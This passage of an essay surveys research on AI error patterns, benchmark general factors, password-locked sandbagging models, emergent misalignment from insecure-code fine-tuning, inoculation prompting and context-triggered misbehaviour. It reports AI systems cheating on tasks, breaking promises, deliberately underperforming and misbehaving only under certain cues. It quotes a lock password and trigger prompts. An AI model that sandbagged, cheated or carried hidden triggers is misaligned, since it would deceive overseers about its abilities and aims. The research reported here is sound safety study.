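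Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as scattered as before or became more so, though that trend is noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

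If this holds for more powerful systems, it supports Kruel's argument, because a takeover would require a long sequence of actions, and models become most erratic over long sequences. But this erratic behavior can be reduced. Combining many attempts at a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, and giving a model more time to reason slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models tested. An agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again, but it can check its work as it goes.

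The measure also needs careful reading. On the programming tasks, each test that the model's code has to pass gets a 1 or a 0. If the code passes a particular test in a share $p$ of attempts, the split for that test is

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}},$$

and dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$. A model that passes nine times out of ten therefore gets an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, simply because it seldom fails. Now suppose we scored honesty in the same way, and a model cheated on a task in three attempts out of ten. Its incoherence would be 0.7, even if it carried out each of the three cheats with great skill. Variation between attempts can mean that a model has no steady aim, but it can also mean that the model has an aim it acts on only some of the time.

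Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective hardly differed from the intended one. Where the two do differ, they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, because better training removes inconsistent errors but not those caused by a mistaken objective. This concern applies only partly to CoinRun's moved coins, because the reward there was correct, but it fits a coding model with a faulty grader very well. *The Hot Mess of AI* and the o3 experiment therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the first examined hard tasks with good scoring and the second examined a model that believed the scoring conflicted with its developers' wishes.

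### Measuring the gap between request and result

Neither kind of study shows how often an agent in everyday use does something its user never meant. In their Schneier on Security essay on genies, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose measuring this with a "Genie coefficient".

An agent can go wrong in two ways, sometimes in the same task. It may take a request too literally, for instance by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. Or it may do what the user wanted but cause damage along the way, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. The standard in both cases is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so people have to judge the results.

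A test would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and tempting shortcuts. Some of the tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers could also make the same request in several settings where the reasonable response differs, to catch agents that had only memorised acceptable responses. They would weight each failure by the harm it would do and judge an agent by its worst behaviour, so that averaging would not hide rare but skilful cheating. They would also mark down an agent that refused everything or kept asking questions, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

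Schneier and Raghavan want testers to run each model with different amounts of freedom, because the software around a model determines what it can access and when it must ask for permission. The coefficient is only a proposal so far, with no scores to compare. A sealed copy also has the weakness that troubled Højmark and colleagues, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

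## Do a model's abilities rise and fall together?

The late o3 checkpoint could keep its promise but broke it, so it failed because of its aims. A system can also fail at its assigned task because it lacks the ability. How likely that is in a very capable system depends on whether abilities rise and fall together. If they do, a machine that could outwit humanity would be unlikely to be very bad at the task its makers cared about most.

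Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. Researchers now run the same statistics on language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

### One number for many tests

Their main tool is factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for most of the differences in a table of scores. This invented table shows five models' scores on three tests.

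| Model | Algebra | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The mean on each test is 50. We can measure how much the fifteen scores vary by squaring each score's distance from 50 and adding up the squares, which gives 3,000. If we replace each model's scores with its average, so that model A scores 40 on every test and model D scores 60, the same sum is 2,400. One number per model therefore accounts for 80% of the variation. A single dimension that accounts for this much of the variation across many tests is a general factor.

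Taking averages amounts, in this table, to principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variation as possible. Factor analysis proper splits each score into a shared part and a part peculiar to the test:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

$x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that every test has the same mean and spread, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The square of the test's loading, $\lambda_j$, is the share of the variation on that test that general ability explains. In the invented table every loading is about 0.84, so general ability explains about 70% of the variation on each test. This is lower than 80% because an average also includes some of the variation specific to each test, so published figures from the two methods are not quite comparable.

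Models A, B and C have the same average score but very different scores on individual tests. Among these three, a model that does better on one test tends to do worse on another. The general factor comes entirely from the gap between them and the stronger models D and E. A sample that mixes very weak and very strong models can therefore produce a large general factor even if models of similar strength are good at different things.

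### The general factor in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) takes its categories from a theory of human abilities that distinguishes, for example, fluid reasoning from quantitative knowledge. The average correlation between its tests was 0.73, according to a summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A general factor with an average loading of 0.81 accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% that a single dimension typically accounts for in people.

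Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability", though their paper's subtitle leaves open whether it indicates intelligence or achievement. The question is fair, because a model trained on more text about every subject will score higher on every test, whether or not it reasons better.

Studies also disagree more about the number of factors than about the size of the correlations. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 and needed three factors to explain the scores, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks,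 since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or the computing power spent on training it. Researchers usually fit one by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead used about 100 models that were already public. They found that a few underlying dimensions were enough to describe performance, and that families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into those capabilities. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests that involved no actions. Such predictions would often fail if large gaps between a model's abilities appeared at random.

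Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the most useful data on the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation (a measure of how similarly two benchmarks order the same models) of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

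This agreement led Epoch AI to combine 39 benchmarks into one index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of models on the same scale, much as chess puzzles can have ratings like those of players.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

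Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why a model's abilities rise and fall together, which would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI considers weak evidence for the contingent world. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled them in with estimates from similar cases, which could make the data look more orderly than it is.

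If a model's abilities rise and fall together for some deep reason, a brilliant system that was useless at one task would be very unusual. If they do so only because developers happen to pay for training in all of them, such a system could result simply from a developer forgetting to pay for training in that task.

### Why the correlations don't settle it

Expensive cars tend to have better engines and better radios than cheap cars, so engine quality and radio quality would correlate strongly across all the cars on the market. They correlate because the buyer's money pays for both. A mechanic can still take out the radio without ruining the engine, and a factory could still ship a good car with a broken radio.

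Model size seems to play much the same role as price. Willison (2026) reproduces a comment from OpenAI that the model best at maths won't necessarily be best at jokes, but that size alone explains much of the variation in performance. Larger models have also usually had more training on more kinds of material. A correlation produced this way helps predict the abilities of the next model a company builds in the usual way. To find out whether two abilities are inseparable within one model, someone has to change one and see what happens to the other.

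In humans, a person can lack one ability even though abilities correlate across people. Scores on mental tests correlate in nearly every population that psychologists have studied, yet a stroke or head injury can take away one skill and leave others largely intact. Some patients lose the ability to do simple arithmetic (acalculia) but still speak and reason well. Other people have the reverse profile. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) mentions "calendrical savants", who can name the weekday of any date across decades and may have marked difficulties elsewhere. However, brain injury usually damages a particular area, and a neural network's skills may not be localized in the same way.

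The correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data means that models' scores on one test typically accounted for about half the variation in their scores on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). So a model could still do much better or worse on one test than its score on another would predict.

### Gaps that nobody designed

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for such surprises by writing questions that are easy for people and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A question could enter the set only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The benchmark has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

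The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Random errors would explain some of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Given several tries, the same five models scored 100%. Judged by what the models can do at their best, most of these failures are therefore lapses in an ability they have.

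Vision looks more like a real weakness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with it than with text. The benchmark shows that even models able to prove difficult theorems have such gaps, which no developer wanted. It can't show how common the gaps are, because the researchers selected questions that some model had failed. The 73% figure also depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures.

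A few of the visual failures are very consistent. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got this wrong three times out of three. Elorian is an AI company that chose its examples to make a point, so they are weak evidence about average performance. Still, it is striking that models from three rival companies failed in the same way. Factor analysis uses differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. Even if the general factor explained 100% of the variation, every model could still be bad at the same thing.

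Models' abilities are also uneven in paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates, from 1 August to 18 October 2026, of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users.

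This is weaker evidence of selective incompetence than it appears, because the term implies tasks of similar difficulty, and serving code may be harder. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. But difficulty measured by human effort seems to matter less than the kind of work. In October the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a much smaller gap than the one between kinds of work (79% and 25%).

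### Strange intelligence

Hibbard thought that a machine that confused a smiley with a human face would be too stupid to threaten anyone. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this kind of inference. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no privileged way to weigh them, so if one formula gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, an equally reasonable formula will give it a quite different score.

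Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single subject, because its architecture and history are so unlike ours. They discuss image classifiers that mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people can't perceive, which counts against critics who take the errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat our weakness for optical illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

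On this account, a bizarre failure doesn't by itself count against a system's general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond the test.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably go too far in doubting that a single scale is useful. They argue partly that skills correlate poorly, both across species and among people, but for people that is disputable at best. Among language models the correlations are high, and one number accounts for between half and three quarters of the variation on the tests that researchers have tried. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that developers and test-writers chose those tests, and that the tests cover a tiny part of what a mind might do. A single scale may predict a model's next benchmark score fairly well but be little help in predicting how it would do on a task unlike any benchmark.

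If they are right, Hibbard and Loosemore can't infer from one absurd error that a machine is too unintelligent to be dangerous. But most of the critics' argument still holds. An undesigned gap could occur in any ability, and makers test the assigned task more than anything else. One would therefore expect gaps in abilities that nobody cared about, and a gap at the assigned task itself would need explaining.

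### Do models improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

One explanation for uneven abilities is that reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scored attempts. A program can score code quickly, but the choice of a new research direction may take years to prove good or bad. Skills that can be scored automatically should therefore improve faster.

Recent results from METR suggest that a model's abilities do not all rise together. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's chart of "time horizons", which rates models by how long a task they can complete, measured in the time it takes people, and adds some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's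 staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the original chart, the length of the tasks that leading models can finish had been doubling every four months.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports similar complaints from interviews with OpenAI researchers, who criticised the agents' research judgement and the "AI slop" they produce. The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that the human lead in ideas would last.

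This explanation doesn't cover everything. Models still miscount the mugs without steam, even though the count is very easy to check. Serving code is also among the agents' weaker areas, even though it is fairly easy to check by running it and seeing whether the answers are right and how fast they arrive. A skill that is easy to check can be trained intensively, but the developer may not do so, or the training may not work well.

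The evidence on the other side also has problems. When success at a task is hard to define, so is failure, and researchers have to rely on opinion. Finding zero useful evaluations would be stronger evidence if we knew how many designs by competent outsiders METR's staff would have accepted. Tasks that need judgement may also just be harder. A clean test would compare tasks that people find equally difficult and that differ only in how easily a program can score them.

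Checkability looks like one of several causes of uneven skill, and probably an important one. It could leave a model weak at its assigned task even if nobody neglected that task.

### When the assigned task is hard to check

AI companies want machines to do alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company is building an automated AI researcher partly because it "could help us solve alignment". The reasoning is that a system able to do AI research could also research how to make AI safe. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts worry progress on alignment might not keep up with the rapid acceleration in other abilities.

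The general factor gives OpenAI's hope some support, because skills in neighbouring subjects tend to improve together. Parts of alignment research are also easy to score. If a model builds a detector for cheating, engineers can plant some cheats and count how many it catches. Other parts are harder to score. If the model proposes a training method to keep a future system honest even when it could get away with lying, no program can score the proposal, and people can't safely wait to see how it turns out.

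Developers could instead train the model on the approval of expert reviewers. It would then learn to write proposals that reviewers approve of, whether or not the proposals are good. The 2019 researchers had the same problem when hurried labellers preferred copied summaries. Kruel assumed that faults would appear early in a system's ordinary work, but a weakness in alignment research might go unnoticed for a long time because a persuasive bad proposal can look like a good one.

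Mathematical results need a lot of checking, even though they are relatively easy to check. OpenAI released a large batch of them from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. People could find that error because a proof is either valid or invalid.

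A company could thus end up with a system that speeds up AI development enormously and adds much less to alignment, even though the company wanted both and assigned it both. This seems the most plausible way for a very capable system to lack skill at its assigned task by accident. It is also milder than the failures in the critics' stories, since the system might be better at alignment research than most people. The lag would still do harm if the system became good at building more powerful models before it became good at making them safe.

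## Can a model be trained to do badly at one chosen task?

Alan Turing described a capable machine that makes mistakes on purpose in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a few arithmetic problems would expose the machine, because it would get them all right. He replied that a machine built for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". His sample dialogue contains a wrong sum, which is unlikely to be an accident given his skill as a mathematician, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

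Turing also distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which its output is false when interpreted. A machine that fakes bad arithmetic makes errors of conclusion while working as designed. This takes more skill than answering correctly, since the machine must also predict which mistakes a person would make. Turing expected a real fault in such a machine to show up as an odd choice of mistake.

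Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed deliberate failure as a safety measure. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its makers limit it to roughly what a person can do. Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that players can see where the attack comes from. For a general AI, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested slow access to memory and at most 10 gigabytes of storage, too little for a compressed copy of the English Wikipedia. They also wanted to build in some human biases. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a plan will take, was meant to stop the AI from planning a successful takeover.

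Most of these limits would also make the AI worse at other tasks. For example, an AI with the planning fallacy would also make bad timetables for hospitals. The storage limit is also outdated, since a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers fits into 7 gigabytes at one byte each. Trazzi and Yampolskiy doubted that a system under such heavy constraints could still be generally intelligent. Later researchers found a more precise method, which is to train a model to imitate a worse one.

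### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted to know whether safety tests could miss a dangerous ability. To check, they needed models with hidden abilities that they knew about, so they made some. They collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one, then fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on both sets:

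$$x \rightarrow \text{weak model's answer}, \qquad \text{password} + x + \text{password} \rightarrow \text{strong model's answer}.$$

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the problems paired with weak answers included a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and explaining bugs in programs. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On every task except the multiple-choice questions, they learned to answer like a model with about 1 billion parameters unless given the password.

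In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) password-locked eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school science questions. The password raised accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points. A model with a 98-point gap scores at most 2% without the password, while guessing among four options would score about 25%. A model can score that far below chance only by identifying the right answer and avoiding it.

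Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on the others, even when each subject had its own password.

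One example can't teach a model to program, so the locked models must still have had the ability, and the lock determined only when they used it.

### When the ability is slow to come back

Fine-tuning didn't always recover the locked model's full ability. On the faulty programs, the model never reached the level it showed with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model became better than the model that supplied them but stayed well short of its own hidden ability, regardless of the number of examples. This is a problem for testing a system that may be better than people at a task, because if it is, people can't supply good examples.

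The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which they only marked the model's attempts right or wrong. This often worked, but not when nearly all the attempts were bad. A model that imitates a very poor mathematician rarely produces a correct solution, so there are few successes to reinforce.

Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons that have little to do with what a model knows. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two locked Mistral models brought their accuracy to only 18–39%, and that results varied widely between trials. Five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought it to 58% and 51%, so an examiner who had tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both models.

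Le and colleagues had much better results with fine-tuning, which recovered 90–103% of the gap in their eleven models. They also looked at how the lock works. A model's internal activity at a given point is a long list of numbers, $h$. They compared these lists with and without the password to find a direction $v$, of length 1, along which the two states differ. Then they replaced the model's position along that direction with the position $t$ that it has when the password is present:

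$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v.$$

Doing this at five places in the network closed 94–101% of the gap without any training. When the researchers moved the position gradually in one model, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then jumped. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous biology, so the model seems to have learned to withhold answers in general, rather than separately for each subject.

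A hardened version of the lock scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. No method that Le and colleagues tried on their own version, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. Yet the model's accuracy with the password was within 4 points of the original, and removing the added component restored the ordinary lock. An ability can therefore survive even when the usual methods fail to bring it out. A model might also choose to underperform without being trained to, and Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in that case.

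These experiments show that a modest amount of fine-tuning can make a model bad at one chosen task while it stays good at many others. But locking an ability is different from removing it or never training it in, and a lock gives little protection against people who can retrain the model.

The model also learned broader locks than Greenblatt and colleagues intended. When they left one subject out of the locking data, the model underperformed on that subject too. When they gave each subject its own password, the locks became weaker, especially between groups that are hard to tell apart, such as easier and harder mathematics problems.

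### A fault in code that spread to everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant, asked for ordinary programming help, wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, because a narrow fault in the training data had produced broad misbehaviour that was absent from the data.

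Two control experiments help to explain the broad misbehaviour. Models trained on secure code, written for the same requests, didn't show it, so training on code wasn't the cause. The other control used the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. These models also behaved well on the standard questions. Only the original examples looked like the work of someone who wished the user harm. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model picks up the intention that would best explain the examples.

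*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* mentions a survey in which researchers who heard about the result before publication were very surprised. The effect has since appeared in three families of models, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it by training models to stop refusing requests in a single area.

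Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once, but that the cure depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push a model back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rates vary a good deal with the judge, usually another model, and with the score that counts as misaligned. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the contrast between insecure code and its controls remains, since both were judged the same way.

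### Keeping a fault inside medicine

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The first remedy tried was to mix in good advice on other subjects. The misbehaviour still spread when bad advice made up one-sixth of the mix. It stopped only when that share fell to one-twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

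What worked was an added penalty. Training lowers an error score called the loss, and they changed the loss to

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour on other subjects},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They measured the change by comparing the probabilities that the new model and the original gave to answers on subjects such as finance. With a heavy enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

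This narrow fault was less stable than the broad one. When the researchers added random noise to the trained parameters, the narrow model's fit to the medical examples worsened faster than the broad model's. When they removed the penalty and kept training on the same examples, the model went back to misbehaving everywhere. The broad fault also fitted the medical examples better, with a smaller change to the network.

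That last result puzzled some readers, since one would expect a specialist in bad medical advice to be better at it than a general villain. In the discussion, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and that training punishes its misses severely. The loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the training answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which always gives bad advice assigns the training answer a probability of 0.6 every time. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. A selective model assigns 0.7 in 95 cases out of 100, but only 0.001 in the 5 cases it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but its average loss is

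$$0.95 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.05 \times (-\ln 0.001) \approx 0.68,$$

which is worse. One reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could assume the answer was yes when in doubt. Another replied that some questions really are borderline, such as one about a pain in the jaw, which could be medical or dental. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would apply to any fault that depends on a condition the model has to judge.

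*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the general finding. The study tested 29 training schedules on one model and one narrow subject, and none produced a model that behaved better elsewhere while fitting the narrow data equally well.

This gives some support to critics such as Kruel. If a fault in one subject tends to spread, a training accident is less likely to produce a model that misbehaves only at its assigned task, and testers have many more chances to notice the fault. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had to deliberately keep their fault narrow, and it stopped being narrow when they continued training without enforcing that.

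But the training mostly spread bad conduct. The models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gave coherent answers 99% of the time, so they hadn't simply broken down. Truthfulness scores did fall in some of the original experiments, and nobody has shown that every skill survives. Still, after only a few thousand bad examples, these models come uncomfortably close to having intact skills and wrong aims. The entanglement that makes a narrow fault unlikely also means that a narrow training mistake can damage a model's behaviour as a whole.

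### Asking for the fault

In October 2025, two groups published inoculation prompting, a much simpler way to confine a fault than a penalty on every other subject. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on a harmless case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to use Spanish, training did little to make Spanish a general habit.

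They then put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code during training. The trained model still wrote insecure code, even when the instruction was absent, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. The same sentence worked on two other datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but had also produced some emergent misalignment. A prompt worded like an effective one but with no mention of a fault didn't help. The effect of these instructions also explains the control with the security class, since a user who asks for insecure code in effect inoculates the model.

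Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in four settings in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test cases. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills the researchers wanted.

So one sentence can achieve much of what the penalty does. But someone has to know about the fault and write that sentence, so inoculation by itself is no evidence that narrow faults arise by accident. It does show that a fault doesn't have to spread. How far it spreads depends on what reason for the fault the rest of the training data suggests.

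### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Tan and colleagues found that inoculation had not entirely removed the models' broad misbehaviour. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring it back, even though that sentence had never appeared in training and asks only for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues examined this more closely and found that several standard remedies leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

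Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

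The effect was stronger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the same questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
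| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly safe in the plain test. Training on good conversations afterwards worked better than mixing. After 10,000 of these conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times the rate without it.

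Inoculation also left some misbehavior that certain prompts could trigger. GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar classroom framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

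These results don't fully agree with the medical experiment, where good advice on other subjects failed to confine the bad advice. The models and data differed, and a fish dish or a block of code may be easier to recognise than a medical question. The fault in the fish experiment was also fairly weak even where it appeared, so it may have seemed confined partly because the model hadn't learned much.

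### Clean data that makes a fault appear

Clean data can help cause a fault as well as hide one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a model learned a behaviour only after they added clean examples.

In the oddest of these, they told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but models can pass on traits to other copies of the same model through seemingly unrelated data. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same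 number of steps didn't produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. In Michael's lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the training data can't show which of them goes with German. The model links the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the trait doesn't show in conversation because nobody there is asking for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that should appear when a prompt mentions Michael:

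$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of examples with the trait, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the others. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 examples from Michael, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they don't test the theory because the researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the curve.

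The same thing happened with misbehaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and it gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of these examples with the model's own normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The clean data had taught the model to misbehave mainly under the inoculation prompt, since the rate under the ordinary prompt was only 4.5%.

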